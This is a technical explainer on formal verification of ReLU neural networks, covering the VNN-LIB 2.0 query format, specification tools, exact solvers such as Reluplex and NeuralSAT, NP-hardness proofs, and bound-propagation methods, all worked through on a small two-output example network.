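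**Several networks.** A query can declare more than one network, or the same one twice. This makes it possible to express monotonicity, the property that an output never falls when an input rises. For the second output of the small network, the query is whether there are two inputs, the first no larger than the second, at which the output falls:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
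  (declare-output B real [2]))

(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [2]))

(assert (>= A[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (> B[1] D[1]))
```

The answer is UNSAT, because y2 = x. If the last line used `B[0]` and `D[0]` instead, the query would concern y1 = |x| and the answer would be SAT. The inputs −1 and 0 are one solution, since y1 falls from 1 to 0 between them.

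The phrase `equal-to` means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, while `isomorphic-to` means that the networks have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A solver can use this information to carry bounds over from one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make the solver drastically more efficient.

A query can also refer to values in the network's hidden layers. In the small network, we could declare the hidden nodes and ask whether h1 and h2 can both be positive at once. The answer is UNSAT, because h1 is positive only for x > 0 and h2 only for x < 0. Such a query depends on the internals of the ONNX file, because the declaration has to name the node whose values it uses.

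### What a query means

Version 2.0 defines the meaning of a query by a procedure that assigns a value to every declared input, computes the outputs and hidden values from the networks, and checks the assertions. The query is satisfiable if some assignment makes all the assertions true. This defines the correct answer, but no solver could find it by trying every assignment.

The middle step needs the exact function that each network computes, and ONNX doesn't define it formally. Roy and colleagues deal with this through what they call a network theory. This is a list of everything that VNN-LIB needs from a network format:

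- the numeric types, and the set of values that each type represents
- the tensors and network models, and rules for deciding which types they have
- a way to refer to values inside a model
- the function that a model computes, and the meaning of comparison and arithmetic

The whole query language is defined in terms of this list, without reference to any particular version of ONNX. When ONNX gains a new number format, for example, only the network theory has to change. The same approach handles `real`. The real numbers replace the numeric types, an idealised version replaces each network, and the other definitions stay the same.

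However, someone still has to supply a network theory for each version of ONNX, and that part of any proof is informal as long as ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks definitions and proofs mechanically). This rules out ambiguities and mismatches between syntax and semantics that a reader of the prose version could easily miss. The Agda version doesn't verify any solver, but it gives future proofs about solvers a precise starting point.

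### Which solvers have adopted it

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick but partial. By the competition of July 2026, seven months after the release, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they didn't support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

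The tools differ a good deal in which queries they support. The developers of PyRAT extended it to queries with several inputs and several networks. Five of the 13 tools, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, entered every scored benchmark, and CORA entered two of the four that exist only in version 2.0, though entering a benchmark doesn't mean solving it. SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. Agate could read version 2.0, but at the time of submission its parser did not support strict inequalities, so it could not have read the query for S above.

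Many solvers also use only a small part of the language internally. The verifier NNV, according to its *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, turns a VNN-LIB file into a lower and an upper bound for each input and a set of half-spaces for the outputs. The standard's developers provide a Python package, VNN-LIB, that helps with such conversions. It checks the types in a query, rewrites the query in disjunctive normal form and can convert it to the format of earlier competitions.

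Solvers that conform to version 2.0 have a command that lists their capabilities. This lets a developer adopt the format first and add support for several networks or hidden layers later. The VNN-LIB project collects these lists in a database that users can search for a solver that handles their query.

### Generating queries from higher-level statements

Writing queries by hand is slow, and negations are easy to get wrong. Several tools derive the queries from a property that the user states.

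DNNV takes a property written in a small language embedded in Python. It negates the property, puts the result in disjunctive normal form and makes one verification problem from each conjunction. This yields four problems for S and one for A. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when it holds in all the resulting problems. If a verifier reports a violation, DNNV checks the counterexample by running the network on it.

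One of their examples concerns a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The property is that whenever the network classifies a picture as a coat, it scores "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker". The negation is a single conjunction, even though the property looks more complicated than a box. The conjunction requires "coat" to have the highest score and "pullover" to score lower than "sneaker". With ten classes, the first part takes nine inequalities and the second takes one, and all ten go in one query.

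DNNV dates from before VNN-LIB 2.0. Shriver and colleagues released its latest version, 0.6.0, in August 2022.

Vehicle is a separate language for specifications, and its developers were still releasing new versions in 2026. In Vehicle, the property that the small network stays in S looks much like the mathematical statement:

```
@network
small : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [2]

@property
staysInS : Bool
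staysInS = forall x . -1 <= x ! 0 <= 1 =>
  -0.5 <= small x ! 0 <= 1.5 and
  -1.5 <= small x ! 1 <= 1.5
```

The arrow `=>` means "if … then", and `! 0` selects the first entry of a list. The user writes the property that should hold, and the Vehicle compiler negates it and splits it into queries. It saves the queries with a plan for combining the answers. After the solver has run, Vehicle uses the plan to determine whether the original property holds, and translates any solution back into the variables of the specification.

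Vehicle's documentation page *Verifying a specification* warns that some constructions increase the number of queries. One is "and" under "for all", as with the safe box, because negating the property turns "and" into "or" by De Morgan's rule. Another is "or" under "there is", where the property is not negated. If a user wants to show that some input makes the first output exceed 0.75, for example, that statement is already a query, and here SAT confirms it. Vehicle keeps track of whether SAT or UNSAT counts as success.

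It also records a fingerprint of each network file. Verification can take hours or days, and the fingerprint lets a user check, without rerunning the solver, that the network has not changed since it was analysed.

Some properties can't become queries of this kind at all. Vehicle rejects statements that mix "for all" and "there is" in a way that no rewriting can separate. An example is the claim that the first output of the small network takes every value between 0 and 1:

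for every y from 0 to 1, there is an x in [−1, 1] such that y1 = y.

The claim is true, since x = y always works. Its negation is that some y differs from the network's first output at every x. A solver can propose a value for y, but confirming it requires checking every x, which is again a "for all" statement. Computing the interval hull has the same difficulty. One query can establish that no output exceeds 1, and another can find an input where the output equals 1, but a single query for the largest output would have to state that one input gives an output at least as large as every other input does.

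## How does a solver decide a query exactly, and how hard is that?

To answer a query, a solver needs the network expressed as constraints. Most of a ReLU network translates directly into linear equations, but each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, and these choices make exact solving hard.

### The network as a list of constraints

For each hidden node, we use one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after it. The small network becomes:

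p1 = x, p2 = −x

h1 = ReLU(p1), h2 = ReLU(p2)

y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h1 − h2

The equations for p1, p2, y1 and y2 are linear. An equation h = ReLU(p) means the same as

(p ≥ 0 and h = p) or (p ≤ 0 and h = 0).

A ReLU is active when it outputs its input (h = p) and inactive when it outputs zero (h = 0). At p = 0, both descriptions apply and give the same output.

Albarghouthi shows that the solutions of such a formula correspond exactly to the possible runs of the network, and that the formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. The method works for any piecewise linear activation function, but not for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that a solver for linear constraints can only enclose between limits. In Albarghouthi's example, the encoding allows an input between 0 and 1 to give any output between 0.5 and 0.73. UNSAT is still a proof with these limits,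 but a solution may describe outputs that the network never produces.

There are two common ways to write the choice between active and inactive. SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combine a search over true and false statements with a procedure for arithmetic, and they accept the choice directly. In SMT-LIB, the language on which VNN-LIB builds, the first ReLU of the small network is

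```
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= p1 0.0) p1 0.0)))
```

where `ite` stands for "if-then-else".

A mixed-integer program has no "or". It consists of linear inequalities, but some variables must be whole numbers. We give each ReLU a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If p always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four inequalities are enough:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ U·b, h ≤ p − L·(1 − b)

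With b = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ p, so h = p and the ReLU is active. With b = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and the ReLU is inactive. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses this form but drops b if L is at least 0, because the ReLU is then always active, or if U is at most 0, because it is then always inactive.

Many encodings use one large constant M in place of both U and −L. If M is too small, the encoding excludes some of the network's real behaviour. With M = 0.5, the small network's inequalities would force x to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a solver would miss a counterexample at x = 0.9. A very large M avoids this problem but gives loose bounds. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting b take fractional values. At x = 0 with b = 0.5, the inequalities allow h1 to be as high as M/2, although its true value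 is 0. Sälzer and Lange point out that a suitable M may not exist unless the query limits every input.

### Two cases for every ReLU

Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and a solver can solve those in polynomial time. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ such combinations.

The small network has four combinations. If both ReLUs are active, or both inactive, x must be 0. The other two combinations are x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and since both of these include x = 0, they cover everything. Suppose that the network must never produce an output in the unsafe box

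B = [0.9, 1] × [−0.1, 0.1].

B lies between the two arms of the V, so no single limit on a weighted sum of the outputs can rule it out. The two cases do:

- If x ≥ 0, then h2 = 0 and y1 = y2. But B requires y1 to be at least 0.9 and y2 to be at most 0.1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y1 = −y2. But B requires y1 to be at least 0.9 and −y2 to be at most 0.1.

Both cases are impossible, so the query is UNSAT and the network avoids B. We could not have proved this from the linear equations alone, because if we ignore the ReLUs, h1 = h2 = 0.5 gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, which is in B.

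Now take the unsafe box

C = [0.8, 1] × [−1, −0.5].

The case x ≥ 0 fails because y2 = x cannot be negative there. In the case x ≤ 0, y1 = −x and y2 = x, so all four limits hold exactly when x is between −1 and −0.8. The solver can return x = −0.9, for example, where the output is (0.9, −0.9). The query is SAT, so the network violates the property. The solver could have skipped the case x ≥ 0 if it had started with x ≤ 0, whereas for B it had to refute both cases.

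Trying every combination is impractical for larger networks. Each prototype network for ACAS Xu has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Most of these are impossible, just as two active ReLUs are impossible when x > 0 in the small network. With one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches at most once as x increases, so 300 ReLUs divide the line into at most 301 intervals. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists only the combinations that occur on some region of the input space. For d inputs and k hidden layers with at most n ReLUs each, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power kd. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and counting regions layer by layer gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸, which is still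 far too many to check.

### How Reluplex puts off the cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which decides whether a set of linear equations has a solution with every variable within given bounds.

Simplex keeps the equations in a tableau. Each row expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. Simplex also keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but they may temporarily break the bounds. Two operations repair them:

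- An update changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
- A pivot solves a row for one of its non-basic variables, which swaps places with the row's basic variable. The solver can then update a variable that it could not change directly before.

If every variable is within its bounds, the answer is SAT. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its row can move in a direction that helps, the answer is UNSAT. This happens for the box B when x ≥ 0, where one possible row is y1 = y2 + 2·h2. Here h2 must be 0 and y2 is at most 0.1, so y1 cannot rise from 0.1 to the required 0.9.

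Reluplex adds a list of ReLU pairs, such as (p1, h1), and allows the current values to violate these pairs' constraints as well. It first repairs the bounds with simplex. Then it picks a pair for which h differs from ReLU(p) and changes p or h so that h = ReLU(p), pivoting first if necessary. This may push other variables out of bounds, so simplex runs again.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output. They say its output equals its input, but their printed equations compute |x|. The two agree on the query's input range, 0 to 1. The printed network is the small network with only its first output, so we can follow the run in the notation above. The query is whether y1 can lie between 0.5 and 1.

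Three extra variables represent the linear equations, and each must equal 0:

s1 = p1 − x, s2 = p2 + x, s3 = y1 − h1 − h2

All values start at 0. The variables h1 and h2 must not be negative, while p1 and p2 have no bounds. The table shows the values after each step.

| Step | x | p1 | h1 | p2 | h2 | y1 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
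| 1. Raise y1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Repair s3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Repair the pair (p1, h1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Repair s1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Repair s2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, only y1 is out of bounds, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which makes s3 equal to 0.5. The solver pivots s3 with h1 and sets s3 back to 0, which raises h1 to 0.5. All bounds now hold, but h1 is 0.5 while ReLU(p1) is 0. The solver raises p1 to 0.5, which pushes s1 out of bounds. Pivoting s1 with x brings s1 back within bounds but pushes s2 out, and pivoting s2 with p2 brings s2 back. All bounds now hold, and so do both ReLU pairs, since ReLU(0.5) = 0.5 and ReLU(−0.5) = 0. The solver returns SAT with x = 0.5, without splitting any ReLU into cases.

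The run depends on some lucky choices. In step 5, the solver could have pivoted s2 with p1 instead of p2. Then p1 and x would have gone back to 0, breaking the pair (p1, h1) again. Such repairs can keep undoing each other, so Reluplex counts them. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, the solver split a ReLU after trying to repair it five times. One branch adds p ≥ 0 and the other p ≤ 0. If both are UNSAT, so is the original query. In the worst case, the solver splits every ReLU and uses simplex to decide what remains, which guarantees an answer but can take 2ⁿ cases.

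### Tightening the bounds

Reluplex also uses the tableau to derive narrower bounds, which can settle a ReLU without a split. The query for B shows how. Pivoting gives the rows

h1 = 0.5·y1 + 0.5·y2 and h2 = 0.5·y1 − 0.5·y2.

In B, y1 is at least 0.9 and y2 is between −0.1 and 0.1, so h1 and h2 are both at least 0.4. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so p1 and p2 are also at least 0.4. But p1 = x and p2 = −x, so x would have to be at least 0.4 and at most −0.4. The query is UNSAT, and again the solver needed no split.

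On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough for the derived bounds to settle all the others. When bounds contradict each other, the solver can also identify which split caused the conflict. If it has made eight nested splits and the conflict follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

The solver can also narrow a range on purpose. If p is known to be at least −0.0001, Reluplex may require p ≥ 0 instead, which makes the ReLU active. Any solution it finds also solves the original query, but an UNSAT result doesn't prove that the original query has no solution, because there might be one with p between −0.0001 and 0.

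In theory, the algorithm is sound and complete. But the implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

### The comparison in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could only handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They arbitrarily chose two ACAS Xu networks, posed eight queries of the form "output at least c", and gave each solver four hours.

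| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi solved three queries and was faster than Reluplex on all three. Its logs showed that it finished quickly when it did not have to split into cases and timed out whenever it did. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their lack of built-in support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating-point.

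All eight queries in the comparison were satisfiable, so it measured how fast the solvers found witnesses, not how fast they proved properties. Katz and colleagues tested only Reluplex on proofs, using ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. They also gave Gurobi an encoding with a single very large constant M for all ReLUs. Tighter limits for each ReLU might have helped Gurobi, since they rule out more of the fractional values with which such solvers start. Mixed-integer methods soon did much better, and by the time Albarghouthi wrote his textbook in 2021, they had verified networks with around 100,000 ReLUs. The number of ReLUs is at best a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a ReLU that stays active or inactive on the whole input set needs no split.

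### Exact solvers since Reluplex

Marabou began as a from-scratch implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), that version had only limited support for reasoning about the network as a whole. The tool has since become a general framework for analysing networks.

In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer returned to the search method of SMT solvers. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, gives each ReLU a variable that is true if the ReLU is active and false otherwise. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes the search as a loop. The solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. It then uses linear programming and an approximation of the network to check whether the choices so far can still satisfy the query. If they can't, it finds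 the choices responsible, records a rule that excludes that combination, and backtracks.

For B, NeuralSAT could first try the first ReLU as active. This gives x ≥ 0, which contradicts the query, so it records that the first ReLU must be inactive. That gives x ≤ 0, which also contradicts the query, so the answer is UNSAT. The recorded rules matter more in larger networks. If two particular ReLUs can't both be active, a single rule removes a quarter of all combinations, and the solver never rediscovers the same conflict in another branch. Duong and colleagues present this rule learning as new among neural network verifiers, although Reluplex can jump back over irrelevant splits. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the developers later added parallel search.

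### Why the problem is NP-complete

All these methods can take exponential time in the worst case, and there is good reason to think that no exact method can avoid this. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

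Katz and colleagues argued that deciding a query for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agree, but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate, since one run of the network is enough to check it. But a certificate must also be short, and they did not show that every satisfiable query has a solution that takes few digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. The list takes one bit per ReLU and reduces the query to a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Their argument also shows that the original certificate can be short. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has a short one, so every satisfiable query has a short satisfying input.

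This certificate works only for SAT. For UNSAT, a solver may have to refute exponentially many combinations, and no known kind of proof is always short. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite question, whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into queries. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Sälzer and Lange use this example, here with the variables numbered from 1:

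(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, which Katz and colleagues call gadgets, do the logic:

- "not" computes 1 − x.
- "or" computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- "and" adds up the values of the clauses. The sum must equal the number of clauses.

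If X2 and X3 are true and the others are false, each of the three clauses has the value 1, so the sum is 3. When every input is 0 or 1, the sum reaches 3 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula.

But network inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 0.5, so is every negated input. The three values in each clause then add up to 1.5, and each "or" gadget outputs 1. The sum reaches its target for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. The translation therefore has to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, or at least close to them. Katz and colleagues added a gadget for this, which computes

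ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a small number ε, and they required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that it holds for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 2ε, for instance, the output is 0, and the same is true at x = 0.5. The gadget excludes nothing.

Their replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and must output exactly 0. The two ReLUs add up to |x − ½|, just as the ReLUs of the small network add up to |x|, so the output is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this gadget the translation is correct. Katz and colleagues had also fixed the gadget in a longer version of their paper in 2021, though Sälzer and Lange note that this version still does not limit the length of the certificate.

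### One output and one limit are enough

The network in this proof has several layers and one output for each variable, plus one for the sum. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, even if the input set and the output condition are both boxes.

Their network for a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2n + m ReLUs. Its inputs range from 0 to 1, and it computes

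y = (the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all variables) − (the sum of ReLU(1 − a − b − c) over all clauses),

where a, b and c are the values of the three entries in a clause. Each variable contributes at most ½, and only at 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts something unless its entries add up to at least 1. The output therefore never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 exactly when the inputs are a satisfying assignment. For the example formula, the network has 11 ReLUs, and the query is whether y can equal 2.

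Sälzer and Lange write the output condition as y = n/2. Since y can never exceed n/2, the condition y ≥ n/2 has the same solutions. Deciding queries of the form "output at least c" is therefore NP-hard, even though their output box has only one finite limit. The eight queries in the 2017 comparison have this form.

Soltanalian sketches an even shorter argument from another NP-hard problem, Max-Cut. The task is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible connect points in different groups. Give each point an input between 0 and 1, and let the network add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, with two ReLUs per edge. The output is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so setting that input to either 0 or 1 gives an output at least as high as any value in between. The network therefore reaches its maximum with every input at 0 or 1, and this maximum equals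 the largest possible number of edges between the groups. For a triangle it is 2, since at least one edge always stays within a group, so the query "output at least 3" is UNSAT.

The Max-Cut network also shows that a small tolerance does not make output ranges easy to compute. Its maximum is a whole number, so rounding down any upper bound less than 1 above it would give the exact answer. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

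Soltanalian shows that exact verification stays hard when small Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias, so the hardness does not depend on the exact weights chosen in the proof. The construction starts from 3-SAT formulas that are either satisfiable or so constrained that every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m otherwise. The original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The gap between the two maxima and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, and the noise is small enough that it almost never changes the answer. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no exact verifier can have polynomial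 expected running time on every network perturbed in this way. The result concerns the worst choice of original network and does not predict how long verification takes on trained networks.

### What makes exact solving easier

The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that a solver can decide a query in polynomial time if this number stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and outputs the network has. With at most ten ReLUs, the solver has at most 1,024 linear programs to solve. This maximum doubles with each additional ReLU, so the result helps only when few ReLUs remain undecided.

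Fixing the number of inputs and layers also gives polynomial time, because the number of regions is then at most a fixed power of the layer width. But the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, which is 30 for the ACAS Xu networks. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If only the number of inputs is fixed and the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

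These limits are a poor guide to actual running times. For a given number of ReLUs, the limit on the number of regions is usually higher in a deep network than in a shallow one. Yet *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports initial experiments in which Reluplex generally performed better on networks with many narrow layers than on those with a few wide ones.

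Deciding a query is NP-hard even if the output condition is a single limit on a single output, so using box-shaped conditions does not remove the worst-case difficulty. Sälzer and Lange explain that queries stay in NP when the conditions combine linear inequalities freely with "and", "or" and "not", because the certificate can also record which part of each "or" is true.

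## How can bounds on the outputs prove a property without trying every case?

A verifier can prove that the reachable set lies in a safe box without computing that set exactly. It only has to find a larger set that contains every reachable output and also lies in the box.

The larger set must contain every reachable output, so a range found by sampling is not enough. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, still reports UNSAT when the ranges it finds by sampling and local search exclude a violation. Its developer acknowledges in the report by Ladner and colleagues that these answers are unsound.

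### Interval bounds

The cheapest outer bounds come from interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. It needs only two rules:

- For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower limit of each term with a positive weight and the upper limit of each term with a negative weight. The upper bound does the opposite.
- For a ReLU, the range [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

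For the small network with x in [−1, 1], p1 = x and p2 = −x both range over [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 both range over [0, 1]. The resulting bounds are [0, 2] for the sum y1 = h1 + h2 and [−1, 1] for the difference y2 = h1 − h2.

These ranges prove three of the four limits of the safe box S = [−0.5, 1.5] × [−1.5, 1.5], but not y1 ≤ 1.5. For y1 to equal 2, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 1, which requires x = 1 and x = −1 at once. Interval arithmetic can't rule this out because it stores a separate range for each node. In deeper networks, the error tends to grow from layer to layer, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

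### The triangle relaxation

A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input p can be both negative and positive. Suppose that p lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The triangle relaxation replaces h = ReLU(p) with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l)

In a plot of h against p, these constraints describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU forms the two lower sides, and no smaller convex set contains the graph. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if its variable b may take fractional values and its constants L and U are l and u.

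In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs, so

h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two inequalities gives y1 ≤ 1, which proves that y1 stays within the limit of 1.5. The bound of 1 is also the exact maximum of y1. Unlike interval arithmetic, the inequalities keep the bounds on h1 and h2 in terms of x, so that when the bound on h1 rises, the bound on h2 falls by the same amount.

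The relaxation also keeps some of the relation between the outputs. Since h1 and h2 can't be negative, neither can y1 + y2 = 2·h1 or y1 − y2 = 2·h2. So the relaxation allows exactly the points with |y2| ≤ y1 ≤ 1, which form the V-shaped reachable set with the space between its arms filled in. This rules out the unsafe box A = [0, 0.2] × [0.5, 1], which no box enclosing the reachable set could do.

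The relaxation can't rule out the unsafe box B = [0.9, 1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. At x = 0, the values h1 = h2 = 0.5 satisfy every inequality and give the output (1, 0), which is in B. B lies between the arms of the V, so no convex relaxation can exclude it, and the verifier has to split the problem.

### Working backwards from the output

A linear program can find the best bound that the triangles allow, but solving one for every node of a large network is slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which avoids linear programs by keeping one upper and one lower line for each ReLU:

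a·p ≤ h ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1

The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is valid for any slope a from 0 to 1, because a·p is at most p when p is positive and at most 0 when p is negative.

The method starts with an output and works back towards the inputs. To find an upper bound, it replaces each h that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each h that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For y2 = h1 − h2, this gives

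y2 ≤ (p1 + 1)/2 − a·p2.

Substituting p1 = x and p2 = −x turns the right-hand side into 0.5 + (0.5 + a)x, a linear function of the input. Setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function larger gives the maximum over a box of inputs, so no search is needed. Here that end is x = 1, so the bound is 1 + a.

The choice of slope can therefore determine whether the proof succeeds. With a = 0, the bound on y2 is 1, which is exact. With a = 0.5 it is 1.5, which only just proves the limit in S, and with a = 1 it is 2, which is too large to prove it. CROWN's rule sets a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the small network u equals |l|, so the rule gives a = 1 and the proof fails, although plain intervals can prove the same limit.

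The verifier α,β-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bounds, a technique called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

In a deeper network, the lines for a ReLU depend on the range of its input, so the method must first bound the earlier layers in the same way. Zhang and colleagues show that for m layers of n nodes each, the computation grows in proportion to m²n³. In 2018, their program took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. On large ReLU networks, it could certify perturbations 19 to 26% larger than its predecessor Fast-Lin could, which gives both lines the same slope. The method also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which it bounds with tangents and lines through the ends of the range.

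### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope carries the dependence between nodes forwards through the network. It writes each quantity as a fixed number plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. For the small network, let x = e₁, so that p1 = e₁ and p2 = −e₁. A common way to handle a ReLU is to enclose it between two parallel lines, here 0.5p and 0.5p + 0.5, and to add a new variable for the position between them:

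h1 = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

h2 = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

The outputs are then

y1 = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

y2 = e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃.

The variable e₁ cancels in y1, so y1 lies between 0 and 1. The range of y2 is [−1.5, 1.5], the same as CROWN's with a = 0.5, because both methods use the same lines. These bounds prove S, although the bound on y2 is looser than interval arithmetic's. A verifier can run both this method and interval arithmetic and keep the tighter range for each output. For the small network, that gives [0, 1] × [−1, 1], the exact interval hull.

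A star set also uses shared variables, but it can restrict them with any linear inequalities, so it can include the full triangle for each ReLU. The verifier must then solve a linear program whenever it needs a range. It can also keep the star set exact by splitting it in two whenever a ReLU's input p can have either sign, with one star for p ≥ 0 and one for p ≤ 0. For the small network, this produces the two arms of the V.

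The verifiers NNV and nnenum use star sets. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's exact analysis can construct the set of all inputs that violate a property. Some of the small network's outputs fall in the unsafe box C = [0.8, 1] × [−1, −0.5], and the inputs that produce them form the interval from −1 to −0.8.

### Splitting the inputs or the ReLUs

When these bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, which *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes as alternating between tightening bounds and splitting the problem.

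For B, cutting the input interval at x = 0 is enough. Neither ReLU's input changes sign within either half, so the lines coincide with the ReLUs and the approximation is exact. With interval bounds alone, a verifier that halves every part where the bounds are inconclusive needs four parts. On the right half, for example, the bounds are [0, 1] for both outputs, and this square still overlaps B. Cutting that half at 0.5 gives one part where y1 is too low to lie in B and another where y2 is too high.

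Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 parts, but halving each of the 784 pixels of a small image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. Halving the range of a single pixel also barely changes the bounds on the output. For image networks, verifiers therefore usually split ReLUs, choosing those that seem to loosen the bounds most. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the verifier PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones.

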